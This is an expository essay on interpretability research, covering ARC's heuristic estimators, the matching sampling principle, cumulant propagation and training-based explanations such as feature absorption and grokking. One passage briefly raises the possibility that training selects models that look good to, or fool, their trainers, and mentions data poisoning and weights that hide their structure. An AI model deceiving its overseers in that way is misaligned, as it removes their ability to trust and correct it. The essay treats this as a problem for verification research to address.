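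Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that does this kind of reasoning. It takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a list of arguments $\pi$, and returns an estimate $G(Y\mid\pi)$. They proposed conditions it should meet, for instance that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments mathematicians find reasonable without also accepting spurious ones.

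Even if every argument is verified as true, a biased selection of arguments can skew the estimate. Suppose $Y$ is the sum of 1,000 terms, each $+1$ or $-1$ with no visible pattern, so the default estimate is 0. Someone who deliberately reveals 300 terms that are all $+1$ can raise the estimate to 300 using only true statements.

### What circuit analysts already presume

Researchers who interpret circuits make the same presumption, usually without saying so. In ARC's example from a vision network, a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron through a five-by-five grid of weights. The natural reading is that the later neuron responds to curves because the earlier one does.

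Those weights alone don't guarantee this, since other neurons feed the later one too. One of them might be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the signal. A proof would have to rule this out, while analysts assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds one. ARC thinks they are right to do so, and I see no practical alternative, but this is the same gap that Lin and Liu call circuit completeness. ARC's programme would make the assumption explicit and tie it to a numerical prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

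### Surprise accounting on a Boolean circuit

If explanations need not be proofs, one needs another way to tell good ones from bad. ARC proposed surprise accounting, which measures everything in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}.$$

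The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but they share a unit, so one can add them.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two trees, each made of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered along the connections. A final gate combines the two trees. The circuit looks random but always outputs TRUE.

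| What the explanation mentions | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the $2^8=256$ possible inputs could just as easily have given FALSE, so the behaviour is as surprising as flipping 256 heads in a row.

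The shortest explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. Each TRUE then carries $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits, and 256 of them total about 106.25 bits.

The next pattern concerns the NOT gates. Each connection in one tree has a counterpart in the other, making 15 pairs, including the two inputs to the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This fixes one bit per pair, or 15 bits in total. Matching gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite inputs, which have a correlation of $-1$.

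How much of this correlation remains after the gates depends on their types, which the explanation doesn't specify yet. Given opposite inputs, an AND and an OR always give opposite outputs, while two ANDs or two ORs agree half the time. Averaged over the unknown types, corresponding outputs agree a quarter of the time, which is a correlation of $-0.5$. Each further layer halves the correlation, so it is $-0.125$ at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and reduces surprise by 15.08 bits, while adding 15 bits to the explanation.

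The last pattern is that wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. It now follows from De Morgan's laws that one tree computes the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always true. The explanation is now complete and, unlike the previous two, is also a proof.

ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here ARC built the circuit by choosing one tree at random, negating a copy of it and joining the two with an OR, so barring accidents there was no more structure to find. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

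The example also shows a difficulty with ARC's hope of finding explanations automatically by using gradient descent to lower the total surprise. The drop to 23 bits relies on the step from 107.25 to 107.17, which is so small that a search guided by the total would have had almost no signal to take it.

ARC has since put less weight on this measure. Jacob Hilton of ARC said in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that it had always been confusing why an explanation should have to meet those particular requirements. ARC now prefers to judge an explanation by the estimates it makes possible.

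### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network that Gross and colleagues had studied. It roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The cubic proof's bound was nearly five percentage points too low.

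A proof may fail to certify the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49 because the direct path could cancel the right answer's lead of about 1.5. An estimator can instead treat the direct path's contribution as a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5. The lead then survives with probability 73%, so the estimator counts the sequence as 0.73 of a success. Over millions of sequences, these fractions can add up to an accurate total, even though the estimator doesn't determine whether any particular sequence is a success.

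Unlike a sound lower bound, the estimate can also be too high. If training had happened to make the direct path work against exactly these sequences, the estimator would still return 0.73 until someone accounted for this. ARC could confirm that the estimate was close in this case by computing the true answer with brute force, which nobody could do for a large language model.

### The matching sampling principle

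In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete standard, which compares estimates made from the weights with random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well in the same time.

Its main motivation is estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose that a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the probability of $10^{-18}$ by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them. The risk is that the three conditions are really the same condition, in which case the true probability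 would be a trillion times higher.

The statement in *Competing with sampling* concerns a network $M_\theta(c,x)$ with weights $\theta$, a random input $x$ and a context $c$, which can be thought of as the question. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant times $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$:

1. $G$ runs in time $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\big)$, the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network would take.
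2. Its error is no worse than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples:

$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The context is included so that $\pi$ can't simply contain the answer, as it could if there were only one question. $\pi$ can't contain the answers to a huge number of possible questions, so it has to describe something about the network that helps answer all of them.

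A mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from the inputs it has tried to the others without an argument connecting them. Suppose an uninformative argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the argument connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator can return 1 only with that explanation.

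This describes the idea well enough to use it but doesn't define it. ARC says it has no definition, though Hilton reports that its researchers agree about nearly every case they meet. The lack of a definition matters because ordinary sampling satisfies the other two conditions on average, so the principle is interesting only because of the condition that contains the undefined word. Hilton calls the principle a "bold conjecture", but it isn't yet a conjecture in the strict sense, since nobody outside ARC could check a proposed counterexample.

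### Why sampling should have no advantage

The case for the principle rests on the older no-coincidence principle, which says that if something happens that a simple heuristic argument implies is wildly improbable, there is a structural reason for it. For example, the presumption of independence might predict an average output of 0.5 for a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, but an estimator that doesn't extrapolate from samples would need another way to find it.

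ARC considers two possibilities. In the first, several gates share inputs, as in the formula with $x_2$, and the explanation can include this fact. In the second, only the first ten inputs matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then identifies those inputs, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations. If there is time for only 512, it treats the rest as evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, which is better but not dramatically so. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in general. It expects to beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure, and it thinks trained networks have that structure.

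The no-coincidence principle alone would be almost impossible to refute, because a defender could attribute any failed heuristic estimate to structure that nobody had found yet. The matching sampling principle is easier to refute because it limits both the length of the explanation and the running time of the estimator. But it is still only a claim that a suitable explanation exists. Only a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", would be of much practical use. It adds that an algorithm that monitors the training process can find the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

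### Counting prime factors

Mike Winer illustrates a mechanistic estimate with the Liouville function $\lambda$ in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), where he writes that he doesn't speak for the organisation. The function is $+1$ for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ for those with an odd number. For example, $12=2\times2\times3$ has three, so $\lambda(12)=-1$. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers up to $2^{30}$.

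Sampling evaluates $\lambda$ at $m$ random numbers and divides the sum by $m$. The mechanistic estimator assumes that $\lambda$ is $+1$ about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. It starts from 0, evaluates $\lambda$ at $m$ numbers and divides the sum by $2^{30}$, so each value changes the estimate only by that number's share of the average. It may pick the numbers at random, as long as it doesn't use their values to estimate $\lambda$ at the others. If $\lambda$ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is around $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003, and the initial guess of 0 is about as accurate as a billion random samples.

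Mathematicians have proved the first assumption in the limit of large numbers, but not the second. The Riemann Hypothesis would imply one consequence of independence, that the sum of the values stays about as small as a sum of coin flips would, but not the full independence that Winer says would follow from it. Chowla's conjecture, that neighbouring values such as $\lambda(i)$ and $\lambda(i+1)$ are uncorrelated, is a separate open question.

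Taken literally, the second assumption is false. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so $\lambda(2i)=-\lambda(i)$ always. If $\lambda(i)=-1$, then $\lambda(2i)=+1$, and the two cancel in the average. An estimator given this fact as advice should therefore stop changing its estimate of the average when it learns $\lambda(i)$ alone. Winer holds that any failure of the independence assumption can be repaired this way, by a heuristic argument that somebody could supply. This works for multiplication by 2, but that is an easy case.

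### Random networks

The best results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks made only of fully connected layers, with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. Each weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, and the inputs are also normally distributed. The task is to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it.

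Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by a list of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, where every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
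2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums, which follow from those of the previous layer by an exact formula.
3. At each activation function, approximate the cumulants of the outputs up to some order $K$ and drop the rest.
4. At the last layer, return the mean.

For a first-layer neuron that receives $3x_1+4x_2$, the weighted sum is normal with mean 0 and variance $9+16=25$. The average of its ReLU is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.99$. After that layer the activations are no longer normal, and dropping the higher cumulants means assuming that the neurons have no joint pattern beyond those described by the cumulants that are kept.

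Wu and colleagues prove that presuming independence is accurate enough for networks with random weights. Their theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a width $n$ that tends to infinity. If the target squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ but no faster than some power of $1/n$, the algorithm achieves an average squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, which is $n$ times as long. This is a derived result, and all its terms are defined. The average is over random weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any single network.

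The error analysis also improved the algorithm. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so approximating their effects roughly adds little error. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink, so the algorithm needs a more careful treatment of terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

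ARC's experiments in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. At a width of 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller than with sampling, and with eight, the version with $K=4$ did worse than sampling. Operation counts overstate the algorithm's practical advantage, because it often took longer to run than sampling. ARC attributes this to code that had not been seriously optimised for the hardware.

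The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a probability. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling can't usefully estimate probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

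Even for random networks, nobody knows how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit or when the width stays fixed while the required error goes to zero. ARC has partnered with the contest platform AIcrowd to run a competition for better algorithms.

### What is missing for trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain nearly everything that matters for the estimate, but training can change this. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let a neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 if all three are $+1$ and 0 otherwise. If an earlier layer makes $x_3$ equal to $x_1x_2$, the neuron's average is $\tfrac14$. If it makes $x_3$ equal to $-x_1x_2$, all three are never $+1$ together and the average is 0. The two cases have the same means, variances and covariances and first differ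 in a third-order cumulant, so an estimator that tracks only means, variances and covariances must give the same answer for both.

A layer of 10,000 neurons has more than a hundred billion third-order cumulants, so ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which ones to track and updating that advice at every training step. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and the updates to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

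In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The advice for this network consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it, and the average output follows from an infinite sum over those coefficients. ARC had so far found an efficient way to approximate the sum only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

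The general form that advice should take is unclear. One proposal is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would amount to compressing the weights. ARC doesn't think this works quite as first stated. Winer says of turning structure into advice more generally that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

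Experiments on trained language models have not favoured ARC's approach so far. Hilton describes tests of methods for estimating how often a transformer with one to four layers would rank a chosen token highest. The probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used the model's internal activations split each final activation vector into two parts, assumed they were independent, and recombined parts from different samples. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for this. The activation-based method used only the last layer and still ran the model on samples, so the result is weak evidence about what a fully mechanistic estimator could do.

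### Objections and replies

A researcher who left ARC in 2025 published a series of objections to its plans. He doubted the no-coincidence principle. He also thought that a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolution in mathematics, and that ARC had made little progress towards it. ARC has largely stopped trying to build that language first. It now works on one class of networks or mathematical problems at a time, where it can compare an estimate with sampling. This avoids the objection about the language for single cases such as random networks, but the objection still applies to the general principle, which needs an estimator that can use any explanation.

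His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data, and analyzing the weights won't explain why the data has that pattern. Such facts have to count as brute regularities. But then what stops someone from treating "the model behaves well when asked to" the same way, when that is the behavior we want to explain?

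ARC's answer in 2026 is to separate the data from the computation. An estimator may use samples to model the data, but it has to deduce what the network does with that data. Winer argues for treating the two differently because gradient descent has selected the network's weights to look good to the people training it, perhaps even to fool them, whereas nothing has selected the facts of nature that way, unless someone has poisoned the data. On this view, how often "Obama" follows "Barack" is a fact about the data, and the model's good behaviour is a fact about the computation. The distinction seems sound to me in clear cases, but it is harder to draw when a model's inputs include text that it or another model wrote.

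The former researcher also argued that the search for explanations could take far more compute than training. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An algorithm that rewards deeper explanations might spend all its compute deriving gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. The Alignment Research Center had seen a version of this problem early on. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple, intuitive argument that it should be feasible.

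ARC now replies that nobody has to choose what to explain, because a single explanation about as large as the network should describe the structure that training put there, and the estimator handles the unstructured remainder by computing for longer. But this reply restates the "train and explain" version of the principle, so it describes what would solve the problem without showing that a solution exists.

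That version needs access to the training process because a network's weights could hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code learns anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient method could recover the structure from the weights alone. ARC hopes to get around this by recording each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. This requires training to build structure in steps that an algorithm can follow with a feasible amount of computation, and nobody has shown that it does.

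## Arguments from training and their unstated premises

ARC's programme depends on how training builds structure, and so do many ordinary explanations in interpretability. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learned, and there is plenty left to explain about how and why the mechanisms form. When researchers do say why a network has some feature or circuit, they often argue like this:

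1. The structure lowers the loss.
2. Gradient descent lowers the loss.
3. So the trained network has the structure.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Many structures would lower a language model's loss, including a word-for-word copy of its training text, and no model contains them all. The argument needs at least six further premises:

- The training signal rewards the structure. The loss must be lower with it than without it, given what the rest of the network already does.
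- No cheaper alternative does as well. Some transformers can build induction heads in two ways, for example, so the usefulness of induction doesn't tell us which way to expect.
- Gradients lead to the structure from the initial weights. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the present weights, so a better solution elsewhere has no effect on it.
- The optimiser and any regularisation, such as weight decay, keep the structure once it has formed.
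- Training ran long enough.
- The thing that researchers measure is that structure, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

Theorists can sometimes replace the unstated premises of an argument from training with exact conditions. They have tried to do this for the Neural Feature Ansatz, a formula that relates a layer's trained weights to the gradients of the network's output. Most arguments from training are less formal, and their strength depends on which premises someone has checked.

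### Feature absorption

One of the better arguments of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders, whose units, called latents, each add one direction when they fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. It fired on most such tokens but not on "short". A different latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", supplied the "starts with S" direction for that token instead. Ablating this second latent on "short" hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

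"A is for Absorption" attributes feature absorption to the autoencoder's training loss, which adds a penalty on active latents to the reconstruction error. Suppose a parent feature such as "starts with S" is present on 50% of inputs, and a child feature such as "short" on 10%, always together with the parent. An autoencoder can give each feature its own latent, or it can let the child's latent represent both features and switch the parent's latent off whenever the child is present.

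| Features present | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both arrangements reconstruct every input exactly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let the features be perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent reads the direction $f_1-\delta f_2$, and the child's latent writes $f_2+\delta f_1$. If the two features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average total activation is

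$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}.$$

In the example it falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.5 as $\delta$ increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. An autoencoder at any point on this line can therefore lower its loss by absorbing more. Chanin and colleagues conclude that gradient descent will favour absorption, "assuming the SAE learns or is constrained to these forms".

That condition matters because the proof compares only arrangements of this form. With the loss as the proof defines it, halving all the weights that feed the latents and doubling the directions that the latents write keeps the reconstruction the same and halves the penalty. One can repeat this without end, so the loss has no minimum. The usual remedy is to hold each latent's direction at length one. The child's latent then has to fire at $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ to write both features, and the average falls from 0.6 to about 0.54,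 so absorption still has the lower loss, but by less. The paper's experiments agree with this corrected formula. In one, the two latents fired at 1.27 and 0.22 when both features were present at full strength, as the formula gives for $\delta=0.78$.

Counting active latents instead of summing their activations gives a stronger conclusion than the paper's. An exact reconstruction needs at least one active latent whenever any feature is present, so every arrangement averages at least 0.5 active latents. With two latents, only the absorbed arrangement reaches this minimum, which requires one latent to write $f_1$ alone and the other to write $f_1+f_2$.

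These loss calculations can't show that training finds the absorbed arrangement. To test this, Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), it learned the absorbed arrangement for that pair and still learned one latent for each of the other two features. The effect was weaker when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present, instead of switching off.

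For autoencoders trained on language models, the premise about measurement needs the most care. Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the activations even though no latent for that letter fired. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and pointed slightly in the classifier's direction. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The measure doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has moved the spelling information to another position, and it misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. Chanin and colleagues therefore think it undercounts absorption. It also covers only spelling, where researchers know the right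 answer for every token.

The argument concerns the autoencoder's training, not the language model's. Gemma-2-2B may still represent "starts with S" on "short", and the classifier could still find it there.

Later papers have worked out more of what the sparsity penalty rewards. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a related case, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. If $k$ children are active, each differing from the shared direction by a residual of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$, then sharing is cheaper than coding every child when

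$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

This result comes from comparing the losses of two solutions. Separate latents add $k\lambda$ to the loss, while a single shared latent adds $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. For three children and $\alpha=0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda=0.375$. On synthetic data, the transition came within 15% of the formula in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a more general theory of which dictionaries are optimal. In that theory, hierarchical features are unstable unless their directions coincide, and absorption stabilises them by replacing them with categories that never occur together, such as "starts with S but isn't *short*" and "short".

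These results still describe optimal solutions. *C²R* (2026) provides a different kind of support by changing the training signal. It attributes absorption to a penalty applied to each input separately, adds a term that rewards consistent use of latents across a batch, and reports substantially less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. We would have little reason to expect this improvement if absorption came from, say, a poor choice of initial weights.

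### Structures that give no partial credit

A structure can be worth a great deal when complete and nothing when half built. Let the inputs be random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the right answer be

$$y=x_1x_2x_3.$$

A network that computes the product $y = x_1x_2x_3$ makes no errors. This function is called a parity because its value depends on whether the number of inputs equal to $-1$ is odd or even. A network that computes only $x_1x_2$ does no better than random guessing, because the average of $x_1x_2\cdot y$ is the average of $x_3$, which is 0. The same is true of a network that computes only $x_1$, since the average of $x_1\cdot y$ is the average of $x_2x_3$, also 0. The LessWrong post *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes this as a lack of incremental pathways.

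One might conclude that gradient descent gets no signal about which inputs matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, show that this is often wrong. Their point can be seen with seven inputs, of which only the first three matter, and a single neuron that outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_7-4).$$

The neuron is active only when at most one input is $-1$, which is true of 8 of the 128 possible input combinations. If the loss is $-y$ times the neuron's output, a small increase in the weight on $x_i$ lowers the expected loss at a rate equal to the average of $y\,x_i$, counting inactive cases as 0. For $x_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ equals $x_2x_3$, which is $+1$ on six of the eight active combinations and $-1$ on two, so the rate is $4/128=1/32$. For $x_4$, the product is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, which is $+1$ on four of them and $-1$ on four, so the rate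 is 0. By symmetry, the first gradient step raises the weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ and leaves the other four unchanged, although this neuron could never compute the product $x_1x_2x_3$ by itself. The step can single out these inputs because the neuron's output, which depends on all seven inputs, correlates slightly with $y$, even though no single input or pair does.

The signal shrinks quickly as the problem grows. In the case that Barak and colleagues analyse most fully, the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs differ by an amount proportional to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $k$ of the $n$ inputs matter. Detecting the difference takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples. With 50 inputs, this is about 125,000 examples if four matter and about $2\times10^{15}$ if ten do.

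Training works on small problems. In experiments with up to 30 inputs, two to four of them relevant, all 15 kinds of network tested learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials, given a suitable learning rate. For almost all of them, the loss stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly. Random search would produce a similar curve, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck, and none of a million training runs did. The weights were moving towards the solution while the loss was flat, so a flat loss is poor evidence that no structure is forming.

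For large problems the pessimistic conclusion is right. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) proves that certain deep learning algorithms fail on functions that other methods learn efficiently, with parities as an extreme case. Intuitively, as the LessWrong post explains, if the relevant inputs are a random subset of all $n$, the useful part of each gradient is exponentially small compared with the noise. The author compares this to hunting for treasure on a large island with a device that answers "warmer" or "colder" correctly with probability $2^{-100}$ and at random otherwise. The argument applies to any method whose updates use only noisy averages over examples. Yet someone can use linear algebra to recover the subset from about $2n$ examples, then hand-code a small network that computes the answer. That structure removes all of the loss and fits in the network,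 but gradient descent won't find it in any feasible time.

Induction heads partly resemble a parity, because an induction head and the previous-token head it relies on are no use for induction without each other. Training still produces both, possibly because a previous-token head is useful by itself, since two tokens usually predict the next one better than one does. The post suggests that language models learn complicated algorithms by first learning simpler ones, and so may end up with algorithms that work but aren't the most efficient. It says this is not even an intuition-level proof, because nobody knows how often predicting real text involves problems like large parities.

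### The circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking

Some networks learn their training examples perfectly but fail on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right after much more training. This is called grokking, and it is puzzling because training accuracy is already perfect when the change happens. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) attributes it to competition between circuits that memorise the examples and circuits that generalise.

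Their explanation starts from the full loss, including weight decay:

$$L=L_{\text{examples}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Even when every answer is right, the first term keeps falling as the network gives the right answers higher scores. Higher scores need larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can lower its loss by relying more on generalisation and less on memorisation, with no change in training accuracy.

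Varma and colleagues identify three ingredients that together produce grokking. The network has a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it grows more slowly, which accounts for the delay. To check that these ingredients suffice, they simulated two fixed lookup tables and used gradient descent to adjust their strengths, $w_G$ (generalising) and $w_M$ (memorising). They model the size of the weights that a circuit needs as $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is the size needed at strength 1. The exponent is $1/\kappa$ because multiplying every weight in a network with $\kappa$ layers by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$.

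For a given total strength $w_G+w_M$, the loss is lowest where

$$w_G^{2/\kappa}P_G^2+w_M^{2/\kappa}P_M^2$$

is smallest. The simulation used $P_G=1$, $P_M=2$ and $\kappa=1.2$, for which the minimum lies at $w_G=8w_M$. The simulated network memorised first and then moved most of its strength to the generalising table, and its test loss fell. When Varma and colleagues made the generalising table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when they let both tables grow at the same speed, it fell without delay.

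When $\kappa$ is below 2, adding a little of the generalising circuit to a network that only memorises always lowers the loss. When $\kappa$ is above 2, a very weak generalising circuit increases the weight-decay penalty by more than it reduces the rest of the loss, so the memorising network is at a local minimum and gradient descent stays there. The generalising circuit still has the lower loss, but something other than the gradient has to start its growth. In a real network, random initial weights that happen to suit the circuit may do this. Varma and colleagues offer the simulation only as a check on the three ingredients and say that they made many of its assumptions for simplicity.

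For real networks, the support for their explanation differs from premise to premise:

| Premise | What it means here | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The training signal rewards the structure | With enough data, the generalising circuit needs smaller weights for the same scores | Experiments, mainly on modular addition |
| No cheaper alternative | No circuits lie between memorising and generalising | Assumed |
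| Gradients lead to it | The generalising circuit forms, but slowly | Earlier work on modular addition; cause of the slowness unknown |
| Regularisation keeps it | Weight decay shifts strength to the efficient circuit | Supported where there is weight decay; grokking also occurs without it |
| Training ran long enough | The network settles at the mixture with the lowest loss | Doubtful for small training sets |
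| The measurement captures it | Any score not due to the known generalising algorithm comes from memorising | Assumed, with known flaws |

The argument behind the first row is that a memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already gets new examples right. Varma and colleagues used this heuristic argument to make predictions about the size of the training set, which they then tested. To measure the efficiency of memorising, they trained networks on random labels and assumed that all the final weights served memorisation. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

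In the same experiments, Varma and colleagues used small training sets to compare networks that started from random weights with networks that started from an already generalising solution. The networks that started from the generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss. Gradient descent from random weights therefore failed to reach the best available solution, even on the task that the explanation fits best.

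"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes its reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so the paper accepts that its explanation is incomplete. It maintains that the explanation isn't wrong, because some other effect, such as a bias of gradient descent towards certain solutions, might also favour efficient circuits. That would fit the observation that grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. But until somebody says how large the other effect should be, no case of grokking without weight decay can count against the explanation.

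It is also unclear how far the explanation extends to language models. Varma and colleagues point out that many circuits contribute to each of a language model's predictions, and that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit gets the training data right. They do suggest applying the explanation to a finding by Singh and colleagues that in-context learning from induction heads fades during long training without weight decay but stays strong with it. Varma and colleagues hypothesise that weight decay preserves the induction heads because they generalise and are therefore efficient.

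### Does one need the training history?

Researchers can also argue in the other direction, inferring that a structure is useful because it is present in a trained network. Naomi Saphra objects to this inference in *Interpretability Creationism*. In the version published by The Gradient, she uses the title phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it helped early in training but no longer does. It may be a side effect that never helped. Or it may make sense only as a precursor to a later feature, as light sensing was to the complex eye. In each case, someone who sees only the finished network can easily invent a purpose for the feature. Saphra still held this view when she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

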